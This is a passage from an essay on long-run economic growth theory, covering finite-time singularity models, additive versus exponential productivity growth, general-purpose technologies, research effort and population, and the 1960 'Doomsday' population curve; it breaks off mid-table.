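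### Infinity and the length of a step

Some of the trouble may lie in treating time as continuous. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, studied a model in which new things arise from combinations of old ones. It builds on the theorist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible, meaning everything that is one step away from what already exists. In their basic version, the number of things M changes at each step according to

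M(t+1) = M(t) + the sum over i of α^i × C(M(t), i)

C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and α is between 0 and 1, so larger combinations are less likely to succeed. The sum is almost exactly (1+α)^M. If α = 0.67, each additional thing multiplies the number of new things per step by 1.67.

This equation has a finite-time singularity only in the limit of infinitely short steps, because each step of any fixed length adds a finite number to a finite number. Bellina and colleagues argue that real systems are discrete and that their singularities therefore exist only in the continuous approximation.

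A simpler case shows how much this changes. Take hyperbolic growth with B = 1, starting at size 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year. In continuous time, the system becomes infinite after ten years. If it adds its growth only once a year, its size is about 6 after ten years, but passes 16,000 in year 15 and 60 trillion in year 17. Growing in steps removes the infinity but only delays the explosion by a few years. This objection need not defeat the 2007 argument, which requires only that demand for resources outgrow any supply. Shorter steps bring the explosion closer to the continuous date, which could matter if artificial intelligence cuts the time between one generation of researchers and the next.

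Patents fit the theory less well. Bellina and colleagues treat each US patent as a combination of technology codes, the categories the patent office uses to classify inventions. The number of distinct codes grew roughly linearly until 1980, while the number of patents grew exponentially. By 2020, it took about 821 patents to add one new code. Inventions still come from combining components, but this produces no singularity because new components arrive at a steady pace. The number of patents also grew faster before about 1860 than afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with ever-faster innovation. However, most patents are minor, so a count of them could miss an acceleration in major inventions.

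### Lists of milestones

Other writers have looked for that acceleration in lists of major events. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised one list in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He took it from Theodore Modis, whose 27 "canonical milestones" run from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

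Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, turned the gaps between events into a rate of change. A gap of 50 years, for example, means 0.02 milestones a year. For the Modis list, the best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This formula puts milestones about 490 years apart a thousand years before 2029, and 49 years apart a century before it. It fits with an R² of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for the exponential curve Kurzweil thought he saw. Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with a singularity in 2027.

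These dates are much less certain than the fit suggests. When Bellina and colleagues fitted the same two lists by a different method, they got 2058, give or take 18 years, for the Modis list and 2016, give or take three, for Panov's. The second date had already passed when they published it. They blame the choice of endpoint. In an old illustration they repeat, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead from population data up to his own time, and Napoleon would have predicted one only 30 years ahead. Their stepwise model puts the next two milestones around 2045 and 2065, though they call the second date purely speculative, and it predicts nothing special in 2058.

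The lists also depend on what people choose to put in them. If someone picks three events from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on back to the Big Bang, the gap after each event will be roughly proportional to its age, whatever actually happened. The result is a hyperbola whose singularity falls close to the date the person wrote the list. The Modis list fits this pattern well, with just under three events for every tenfold stretch of time. Panov's list includes both the end of the Cold War and the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main animal groups appeared. Someone writing a million years from now would be very unlikely to put the two on the same list. Two people can also independently divide the recent past more finely, so this habit could affect both Panov's list and Kurzweil's even though, as Korotayev stresses, Panov worked independently.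 A close fit to a hyperbola could therefore come from either this habit or a real acceleration.

Korotayev himself sees no reason to expect technology to suddenly develop many orders of magnitude faster around 2029. He interprets the date as a sign of an inflection point, after which change will gradually slow down. But Bellina and colleagues point out that these models include no shortage of resources or other limit that would cause a slowdown, so the models can't predict when one will begin.

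### Growth without resets

Smooth change could avoid both the singularity and the collapse. In the 2007 equation, a city's growth rate is (Y0·N^(β−1) − R)/E. Suppose people spend a constant share of their income on maintenance, instead of the fixed amount R. Suppose also that the resources needed to add a person, E, rise smoothly with population, in proportion to N^ε. The growth rate is then proportional to N^(β−1−ε). The table shows the results for β = 1.15 and an initial growth rate of 2% a year.

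| ε | Growth rate once the city is ten times as large | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 333 years |
| 0.10 | 2.2% | 1,000 years |
| 0.15 | 2.0% | no singularity |
| 0.20 | 1.8% | no singularity |

The singularity disappears if the cost of adding a person rises at least as fast as income per person. For a city that grows tenfold, the cost would have to rise by at least 41%, which longer schooling and more expensive housing could easily cause without any single innovation. Falling birth rates also slow growth without a reset. In the last row, growth keeps slowing but never stops.

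Collapse is not inevitable either, because people who spend a share of their income can cut back in a shortage, at least until they reach subsistence. Whether the decline stops then depends largely on the kind of shortage. If a city outgrows a river that supplies the same amount of water every year, each departure leaves more for those who stay. Once this gain outweighs the productivity lost as the city shrinks, the population stabilizes. If the city has emptied an underground reservoir, departures do not refill it, and the decline can continue.

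A defender of the theory could correctly reply that smooth improvement is still innovation, and open-ended growth on finite resources does need innovation. If the supply of a material is fixed and the number of people using it grows by 2% a year, use per person must fall by about 2% a year for as long as growth continues, which may eventually become impossible. But the required rate of improvement is constant, and many small improvements could meet it.

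The evidence still supports part of the urban argument. Larger cities seem to make people more productive, since Keuschnigg's exponent stayed clearly positive after all his controls, in both small and large labour markets. If that advantage feeds back into growth faster than costs rise, the equation cannot hold for ever with the same parameters. To show that growth needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals, West and his colleagues would also have to show that costs lag behind income for long periods and then jump.

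## The argument that steady growth needs new general-purpose technologies

Even if West is wrong about collapse, growth might still slow without major transitions. Economists who hold this view argue that each major technology opens up a limited set of opportunities, and that growth slows as people use them up, until a new general-purpose technology provides more.

### How one technology leads to others

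*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) set out the three criteria for a general-purpose technology that economists still use: wide use, continued improvement and further inventions by users. The electric motor shows why the third criterion matters. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large motor saved some fuel. The larger gain came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work instead of lining them up along a drive shaft.

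Redesigned factories create a bigger market for motors, so motor makers improve them, which makes further redesigns worthwhile. But each side's investment pays off only if the other also invests. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal only at arm's length in the market, both will innovate "too little, too late". They also slow down if they can't forecast each other's progress. The timing of growth therefore depends on how well the two sides coordinate, as well as on when someone invents the technology.

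Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg turned this into a theory of growth cycles in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. A new technology is of little use until people have developed enough components to go with it. In the first phase of a cycle, resources go into developing these components, and output grows slowly or falls. In the second phase, there are enough components for producers to switch to the new technology, and output rises.

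A simplified example with invented numbers shows the cycle. Suppose productivity rises with the square root of the number of components, the old technology has 100 of them, and the new one is twice as productive with the same number. The new technology matches the old one once it has 25 components. If a tenth of the workforce leaves production to design five components a year, output is 10% lower for five years. Growth then starts at 10% a year, but it falls to 2.5% by 20 years after the design work began and 1% by 50 years, because each extra component adds less than the one before.

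Real economies need not show such a clear dip. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models an economy whose sectors adopt the technology at different times. Each adoption produces its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. National statistics might then show a few shallow dips, which would be hard to tell from ordinary recessions.

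### Do opportunities run out?

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005), in *Economic Transformations*, make the broadest historical case that growth depends on a succession of general-purpose technologies. They list 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, and include ways of organising work, such as the factory system. Each one makes new lines of research worth pursuing. Electricity, for example, made it worth trying to invent the radio, the refrigerator and the computer. They think growth would eventually slow if no new general-purpose technology opened up further research, but they don't expect every one to start with a slump or raise the growth rate.

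In *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005), Ola Olsson models how opportunities for innovation run out. He treats ideas as points in a space of possible technologies. Small innovations combine existing ideas and fill the gaps between them, leaving fewer gaps for later inventors. As the returns to small innovations fall, firms have more reason to gamble on radically new ideas. If one succeeds, it opens new gaps, and the next transition begins.

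Opportunities run out in Olsson's model because a combination always lies between the ideas it combines. Bellina and colleagues assumed instead that every new thing adds to the possible combinations, and their basic model produces explosive growth. Both are assumptions about how invention works, so we need evidence to determine whether growth slows between major technologies.

### Growth by constant amounts

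The most direct evidence is the roughly linear growth of TFP. If TFP starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% after 50 years, when TFP reaches 2. To restore 2% growth, the annual increment must double to 0.04. After another 50 years TFP is 4, growth is 1% again, and the increment must double to 0.08. If the increment stays at 0.02 throughout, growth falls to 0.67% after a century and 0.4% after two.

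Growth that follows this pattern needs larger increments from time to time. If the increment doubled every 50 years, growth would stay between 1% and 2% indefinitely. West's theory, by contrast, requires the intervals between resets to shrink.

People would also keep getting richer even if the yearly increments to TFP never got larger. Higher TFP makes it worth investing in more capital, so output per worker rises faster than TFP. If capital receives a third of income, output per worker is proportional to TFP to the power 1.5. In the example, output per worker starts at 1 and rises by 0.03 in the first year. After 50 years it is rising by 0.042 a year, although its growth rate has halved from 3% to 1.5%. In Philippon's model, the yearly gain in living standards increases without limit while the growth rate approaches zero.

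Philippon explains constant increments by how ideas build on one another. A microscope may help chemists find new molecules, which then improve people's health, but the chain ends there. For growth to be exponential, the molecules would also have to help people build better microscopes, which would reveal more molecules. Computer chips come closer to forming this kind of loop. He thinks such a loop is almost impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

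### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

Philippon has TFP data for the United States from 1890 onwards. For earlier centuries he uses British GDP per person, raised to the power 2/3, as a stand-in for TFP. This assumes that hours worked per person and capital's share of income stayed constant, which he calls "heroic assumptions". The table shows the increments he finds and the growth rates they imply, with each country's TFP set to 1 in 1890.

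| Period | Country | Yearly increment | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | Britain | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1890–1933 | US | 0.017 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 1933–2019 | US | 0.057 | 3.3% | below 1% |

He describes this history with a model in which TFP rises by a fixed increment until a break occurs. At each break, the increment resets in proportion to the level TFP has reached. Breaks happen at random, with a chance of 0.5% to 1% a year, or about one every 100 to 200 years. Long-run growth depends heavily on these breaks. If a break restored growth to 3.3% once a century, TFP would rise about 18-fold in two centuries, compared with 7.5-fold after a single break.

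The exact date of a break matters much less. Philippon asks what would have happened if the American boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. In the additive model, TFP today would be about 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. If growth were exponential, TFP would be 58% higher and output per worker would be twice as high, which he finds implausible.

The three breaks account for only part of the increase in the table since 1650. Some of it comes from switching from British to American data, which use a different measure. Between 1890 and 1914, when the two countries' data overlap, the American increment is about three times the British one, a jump nearly as large as the rise at 1933.

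### The statistical test

When growth is slow, it takes at least a decade to tell a straight line from an exponential curve. With a 2% trend and random errors of 1%, the linear and exponential forecasts take about ten years to differ by twice the typical error. The economist Robert Solow helped make exponential growth the standard assumption in the 1950s, using data for 1909 to 1949. Jones and colleagues show that his data could not have established whether growth was linear or exponential, because the break around 1930 made the series look curved.

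Their February 2026 paper therefore compares forecasts made ten years ahead, using US data from 1890 to 2022, excluding 1942 to 1946. In the additive model, TFP rises by an amount that can drift over time, and in the exponential model, by a percentage that can drift in the same way. For each year, both models use only the TFP data available ten years earlier to assign probabilities to possible TFP levels. A model scores well if it gave a high probability to the level that occurred.

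The test starts with a 90% probability on the exponential model and updates it as the scores accumulate:

odds on additive = (1/9) × exp(0.25 × lead in total log score)

The factor of 0.25 makes the odds respond less to each difference in score. It is included because both models are simplifications and their error estimates may be too small. The additive model reaches even odds only when its total log score is nearly 9 higher than the exponential model's. Its probability stayed around 10% until the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100% and remained there apart from a short dip in the 2000s. When Jones and colleagues scored only the central forecasts, the typical error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one, on a scale where TFP in 1890 equals 1.

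Even if growth were exponential, the additive model could look better by chance. To find out how often, Philippon simulated 5,000 exponential histories of 73 years each and ran a simpler forecasting test on them. The additive model won by as large a margin as in the real postwar data in about 2% of the histories, and in about 4% of those that included a slowdown, as the American one does.

The international evidence is weaker than the US evidence. Philippon's 2022 paper reported that the additive model outperformed the exponential model in all 23 countries in the main sample. In the 2026 paper's table of forecast errors, the exponential model has smaller errors in Greece, although the text names Ireland as the exception. The results for China are ambiguous because growth there jumped around 1980. Jones and colleagues narrow their claim in a later version of the paper. They find strong evidence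 of "conditionally additive" growth in the United States and describe the international data only as consistent with it.

### Criticism of the additive model

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the additive model's postwar advantage to its treatment of volatility rather than its trend. American productivity growth became steadier after 1954. The additive model predicts this because shocks of a constant size become smaller percentages as TFP rises, but a standard exponential model doesn't. The post finds the postwar data about 50 times as likely under the additive model. Once both models allow volatility to decline, the ratio falls to 1.56, which would raise a 10% probability that the additive model is correct to only 15%.

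Jones and colleagues later let volatility change up to three times in both models, and the probability of additive growth still ended near 100%. Their result differs from the post's partly because the post scores one-year changes around a fixed trend, whereas they score ten-year forecasts. An exponential model scores badly on ten-year forecasts when it projects a run of good years forward and the growth doesn't arrive. So the additive model is probably better for forecasting a decade ahead, but this doesn't establish that TFP follows a straight line.

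A curve between a line and an exponential might fit as well, and Jones and colleagues accept that they can't rule one out. If the yearly increment rose in proportion to the square root of TFP, growth that starts at 2% would fall to 1.3% after 50 years, instead of the 1% implied by a line. The milder claim about transitions would still hold, but the next transition wouldn't be needed as soon.

The older British data provide much less support. With three breaks, the additive model has 11 adjustable numbers, while a plain exponential curve has two, so the additive model is bound to fit better. *Report likelihood ratios* gave an exponential model the same number of breaks and found it more likely than the additive model by a factor of 3,742, though the post warns that a ratio so large may reflect a programming error or a poor fit by the software. The data could hardly distinguish the two anyway,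 because between 1650 and 1830 a straight line and an exponential curve with the same endpoints never differ by much more than 3%.

If British growth was exponential between the breaks, its rate would have held steady without the break of 1830, which raised it. In that case, the evidence that growth slows without a new technology comes mainly from a single long decline in the United States since the 1930s.

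The East Asian data add little evidence. TFP in Taiwan and South Korea rose in nearly straight lines even during their fastest growth, but countries that are catching up usually slow down as they approach the leaders, as a commenter points out below *Is growth linear not exponential*, a Roots of Progress post on the same paper. Their slowdown is therefore weak evidence about growth in the leading countries.

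The economist Tyler Cowen raises two other doubts in a blog post about Philippon's work. GDP in rich countries looked exponential until recently, even if TFP did not. TFP is also what remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, so it may miss innovations built into new machines. TFP growth could then slow even if innovation continued at the same pace.

Philippon answers the first doubt by arguing that a growing capital stock makes GDP curve upwards even when TFP rises in a straight line. Rising education also contributed to growth. His American series is close to linear only if TFP includes the gains from better schooling. When those gains are excluded, the increments in one of the series he tests shrink somewhat over time. He also cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of growth in output per worker over 60 years came from the fuller use of talented women and Black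 men, whom employers had shut out of many jobs. Neither schooling nor access to jobs can keep improving for ever. If the increments from technology itself were already shrinking while these changes added to growth, growth could slow faster than the additive model predicts.

### Do the breaks match the technologies?

Even a clear break in the data doesn't show what caused it. Statistical tests leave little doubt that American growth changed around 1930, but Philippon can only place the change between the late 1920s and the start of the Second World War. He attributes it to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine. The 1830 break is less certainly linked to steam, and no obvious general-purpose technology explains the 1650 break.

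Philippon suggests the earliest break may have come from people working more. Cottage industry spread through the English countryside after 1650, and a larger share of the population probably worked. His stand-in for TFP would count the extra hours as better technology. England also had no food crises between 1650 and 1725, while France did.

Steam power spread slowly. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Nicholas Crafts (2004) estimated its contribution to the growth of British output per worker using growth accounting, which adds up the gains from each source. Steam contributed only about 0.02 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830, 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850, and a peak of about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine. On Philippon's figures, growth in output per person rose by about 0.9 points at the 1830 break,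 and steam would explain only about a fifth of that rise.

Growth accounting may understate steam's importance, because it credits other industries with the inventions that steam encouraged in them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg emphasise these effects. But if a technology's main effects appear under other industries in the accounts, it is hard to show that the technology was necessary.

Electricity fits the theory better. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. By 1919 they supplied more than half. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David (1990) attributes the delay to the time it took to replace old factories and learn how to design new ones. The break in TFP came about half a century after the first power stations, which is consistent with a long phase of investment before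 the gains.

Philippon relies on the economic historian Alexander Field's finding that 1929 to 1941 was the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history. But Field explains the period differently, tracing much of that progress to new roads, which improved transport and distribution, and to research laboratories in industries such as chemicals. In a 2008 paper he questions whether economic history needs the concept of a general-purpose technology, since the criteria are loose enough to admit many inventions and historians can study each one's contribution without deciding whether it qualifies.

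The computer fits least well with a simple link between these technologies and breaks. It meets all three criteria, but the American increment did not have a second lasting rise. When Jones and colleagues allowed for two breaks, they found clear evidence only for the one in the 1930s. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar count seven general-purpose technologies in the twentieth century, including the aeroplane and the internet, so most of them had no break of their own.

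*Is growth linear not exponential* asks whether the computer's effect is still to come, just as electricity's took decades to appear. Philippon instead suggests that the productivity slowdown of the late 1970s may have come from the fading gains of electricity, and the pickup in the late 1980s from information technology. If so, the economy needs new general-purpose technologies just to keep the increment constant, and growth depends on them more than his own model implies. But these are small changes in one country's data, and nobody can observe how far the increment would have fallen without computers.

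## The argument that growth needs researchers, not transitions

Growth in the leading economies may be slowing because the number of researchers is not rising fast enough, which is a simpler explanation than a shortage of major technologies. If ideas come from people who look for them, and each idea is harder to find than the last, steady growth requires ever more researchers. Charles Jones (2021) reviews this theory, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. In this theory, research inside the economy produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population increases. The theory does not require a new general-purpose technology or any other step change.

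### From Romer's equation to Jones's

The theory describes the search for ideas with one equation:

dA/dt = A^φ·L^λ

A is the stock of ideas and L is the number of researchers. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if λ is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is above 0 if earlier ideas help, as the microscope helped biologists, and below 0 if people have already found the easiest ideas.

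In the simplest version of Romer's 1990 model, φ and λ are both 1, so dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed number of researchers would produce exponential growth forever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. Jones objected in 1995 that φ = 1 was arbitrary and didn't fit the data, since research had expanded greatly without a matching rise in growth.

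If φ is below 1, the growth rate of ideas is L^λ/A^(1−φ). It stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. With the number of researchers growing at a rate n, the top grows at λn, while the bottom grows at 1−φ times the growth rate of ideas. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of ideas = λn/(1−φ)

The economy tends towards this rate. If ideas grow faster, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and their growth slows. If they grow more slowly, the reverse happens.

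In this equation, a major technology that makes researchers more productive raises growth only temporarily. Suppose one invention permanently doubled what every researcher could discover. With 1−φ = 3, the stock of ideas would eventually be 26% larger than it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate would return to its old value.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

The number of researchers needed for steady growth depends on 1−φ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with productivity growth in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, research effort had risen a great deal while productivity growth had stayed the same or fallen. The table gives some of the paper's estimates, as Jones reports them, assuming λ = 1. The last column follows from the equation.

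| Field | 1−φ | Research effort needed to keep the same growth rate after productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| US economy | 3 | 8 times |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times |

Chips are the most famous case because their transistor density doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Each doubling required only a little more research than the last, but over many doublings the research effort rose 18-fold from the early 1970s.

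For the whole economy, if research effort grows at 4% a year and 1−φ = 3, growth is 4%/3, or about 1.3% a year. The assumed 4% is close to the 4.1% a year at which research employment in the rich countries of the OECD grew between 1981 and 2003, and the result matches Jones's figure of about 1.3% a year for US TFP growth since 1950. But the match is weak evidence for the theory, because the estimate of 3 itself comes from comparing research effort with TFP growth.

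Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the study, questions whether "harder" is the right word. Bloom and colleagues count a 1% improvement as the same achievement at every level of productivity, although 1% is a larger absolute gain when productivity is higher. The objection holds for chips, where each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971, but not for the economy as a whole. There, 1−φ = 3, so φ = −2, which means that even improvements of a fixed size take more and more research.

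A supporter of the previous section's theory could reply that these figures describe only one technological era, since they begin in the 1930s, around the time of Philippon's last break. Ideas might get harder to find only until the next general-purpose technology arrives. The data can't rule this out, but computers spread during the same period and didn't reverse the decline in what each researcher achieved.

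### How small inventions add up

In the equation, the stock of ideas changes smoothly, but inventions arrive one at a time. Several models show how separate inventions can produce steady growth.

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) starts from the fact that new ideas often combine old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and 100 ideas make 4,950. There are soon more possible combinations than a society has the resources to develop, so growth depends on the share of output it spends on developing them. Opportunities never run out in this model, so growth doesn't need a major technology to replenish them.

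Most combinations are useless, though, and a new technique matters only if it beats the best one available. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random tries. After 100 tries in an industry, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1 in 101. If the total number of tries grows by 4% a year, an industry can therefore expect a new best technique about once every 25 years.

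How much each breakthrough raises productivity depends on how rare very good techniques are. Suppose a technique twice as good as the current best is always eight times as rare as one that matches it, which corresponds to 1−φ = 3. Breakthroughs then typically raise productivity by about 40%. One industry's productivity would stay flat for decades and then jump, but the average across many industries would grow by about 1.3% a year. Growth in a typical year would be within about 0.3 percentage points of that average if there were 1,000 equal and independent industries, and within about 3 points if there were only ten.

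Overall growth can therefore be smooth even if every industry advances in steps. A general-purpose technology upsets this averaging because it improves many industries at once. Growth then comes in waves, even if its long-run average would have been the same without them.

Kortum's result holds only if excellent techniques are not too rare. If they are too rare, each doubling of the number of tries may add only a fixed amount to the productivity of the best technique. Exponentially growing research would then raise productivity by a constant amount each year, as in Philippon's data.

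Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) shows how combining ingredients into recipes can restore exponential growth. Twenty ingredients make about a million possible recipes, and 40 make about a trillion. Suppose each doubling of the number of recipes adds a fixed amount to the productivity of the best one. Each new ingredient then adds that amount, because it doubles the number of recipes, and the best recipe from 40 ingredients is about twice as productive as the best from 20. Productivity therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, and it grows exponentially if researchers find new ingredients at an exponentially growing rate.

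Unlike the basic version of Bellina and colleagues' model, this model doesn't explode, because a successful recipe doesn't automatically become a new ingredient. How combinations affect growth therefore depends on this assumption, which historical growth data can't easily test.

### Growth from a constant flow of new goods

Growth may not even need more researchers. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) models an economy in which a constant population introduces a constant number of new goods each year. The number of goods grows ever more slowly in percentage terms, yet real GDP can keep growing at a constant rate. This is because statisticians measure real GDP by comparing the quantities of goods in two neighbouring years at the same prices, then linking these yearly comparisons into a series.

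Suppose, for example, that shops always sell 20 kinds of good, and that one new kind replaces the oldest each year. People divide the same total spending equally among all 20. After its launch, each good gets 2% cheaper every year, adjusting for improvements in quality. Real GDP then grows by about 2% a year and is seven times as large after a century. But shops still sell only 20 kinds of good, and people buy only about one and a half times as much of each just before it is replaced as they did at its launch.

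The result depends on people moving their spending to newer goods. If they kept spending most of their money on old goods that had stopped getting cheaper or better, measured growth would fade.

It is less clear how much better off people would be after a century of such growth. According to the 2024 version of the paper, measured GDP growth might not mean higher welfare over the long run. Horii's October 2025 revision links GDP growth closely to a monetary measure of welfare, roughly the income people would need at fixed prices to be as well off as they are.

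Horii mainly criticizes growth models for needing exact assumptions. Romer's model gives steady growth only if φ is exactly 1, since growth fades if φ is any lower and explodes if it is any higher. Horii cites a proof by Growiec that every model of exponential growth contains at least one such assumption. In Jones's theory, the exact assumption is that population grows in proportion to its size. Jones defends it by arguing that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. But birth rates can fall, and a population can shrink even while people are still having children.

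Horii's model shows that steady growth is possible without major transitions or a growing research force, but not that rich countries have achieved it, because their research effort rose sharply while they grew. A shrinking population would also threaten the model's constant flow of new goods, since fewer and fewer people would be available to develop them.

### What happens when the number of researchers stops growing

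Most growth since 1950 has come from changes that cannot continue for ever. Jones gives a rough breakdown for the United States, where GDP per person grew by about 2% a year.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people working in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

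Population growth is the only source of income growth that could in principle continue indefinitely. The share of people in research has an upper limit, as do schooling and access to jobs. Once the other sources are exhausted, income per person would grow by only 0.3% a year and take more than two centuries to double.

That figure could be too low. It is based on the assumption that a 1% increase in the number of researchers eventually raises income per person by a third of a percent. Jones cites a study of European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 in which the estimated effect is 0.7% to 1.3%. Population growth of 1% a year would then be enough to support growth in income per person of about 0.7% to 1.3% a year. He suspects that such regional estimates are higher partly because some places gain at the expense of others.

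Research employment in the OECD has already begun to grow more slowly. It grew 4.1% a year before 2003 and 2.8% a year between 2003 and 2018. By the formula, that slowdown would eventually reduce the growth of ideas from about 1.4% to 0.9% a year. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but some Chinese research may help China catch up without producing ideas that are new to the world.

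A shrinking population would have a larger effect. Fertility in high-income countries averaged 1.7 births per woman in 2015–2020, below the two or slightly more needed to keep a population constant. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what would happen if the whole world had fertility this low. The next table shows the results of his equation with λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3, starting from growth of 1% a year and a stock of ideas of 1.

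| Yearly change in the number of researchers | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Stock of ideas after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.7 |
| +1% | 0.56% | 0.44% | 1.8 |
| None | 0.40% | 0.25% | 1.6 |
| −1% | 0.28% | 0.13% | 1.4 |

With a constant number of researchers, the stock of ideas still grows without limit, but it takes about 33,000 years to rise tenfold. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, the stock never rises above 1.59 times its starting level. Living standards stop improving while the population shrinks, which Jones calls the "Empty Planet" result. Romer's equation also leads to a ceiling, at 2.7 times the starting level, so the result doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find.

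The outcome is far from certain. Fertility could recover, perhaps because families or communities that have more children become a larger share of the population. Jones also studies a model in which parents choose how many children to have. In that model, growth can continue if society corrects a harmful population decline early enough, but after a long delay even the best available policy may fail to restore growth.

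Discussing *The End of Economic Growth?*, Kortum (2022) said he wasn't sure that he cared if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times as rich as people today. He was questioning here how bad stagnation would be, not the mechanism behind it.

### Would a replacement for researchers be a transition?

On this theory, steady exponential growth needs research effort to keep expanding, and population growth can't sustain that indefinitely on a finite planet. For a long time, though, the extra effort could come gradually, from a larger share of the existing population doing research. Jones notes that the world has fewer than ten million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. If economic development in China, India and elsewhere tripled that number, income per person would eventually be 44% higher. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016, and Jones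 cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the next century.

These reserves are large. If the world's population stayed at eight billion and the number of researchers kept growing by 3% a year from ten million, it would take almost 150 years for one person in ten to be a researcher. If the population instead fell by 1% a year, it would take about 110 years. Both figures are optimistic, because later recruits would probably be less suited to the work. Better training could help, but Jones thinks it can't replace growing numbers forever, because it raises each researcher's ability by a limited amount.

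After that, something other than people would have to do more of the research, and artificial intelligence is the obvious candidate. This too could happen gradually. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have been taking over research tasks for more than a century, and US growth has not risen, although it might have been lower without them.

One could reply that replacing human researchers would itself be a major transition, however slowly it happened. Suppose the number of human researchers falls by 1% a year and machines do just enough research to keep total research effort growing by 3% a year. People would do half of the research after 17 years and 2% after a century. Growth would remain at 1% a year throughout, so the change would not be visible in a chart of output.

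Replacing human researchers with machines would still count as a transition, provided it didn't take too long, because it would remove the ceiling that a shrinking population puts on the stock of ideas. The theory therefore leaves room for a need for transitions, but a much weaker one than in West's argument, where resets must come faster and faster, or in Philippon's, where the yearly increment must keep jumping. One replacement could be enough if machine research could keep expanding. If machine research expanded by more than the 3% a year needed to keep growth steady, growth would speed up.

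## The view that growth accelerates smoothly

Jones's theory takes population growth as given. For most of history, though, better technology also increased the number of people the land could feed. A larger population then found more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further. On one view, this loop explains the whole record of growth up to the twentieth century. Farming and industry would then be results of this loop, and they would appear in the data as small deviations from a single accelerating curve.

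### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food. The three electrical engineers argued that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. Their best fit was

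N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here N is world population and τ is the number of years until the singularity, which they placed at 2026.87 (Friday 13 November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population (B is about 1).

The curve can't hold for all of the past. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues thought technology would keep pace with population, so that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To avoid the singularity, they proposed that society hold the average family to just over two children, which meant roughly halving the birth rate.

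The next table compares their curve with the population figures in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each growth rate is the yearly average for the following ten years.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.43 billion | 2.52 billion | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
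| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.69 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |

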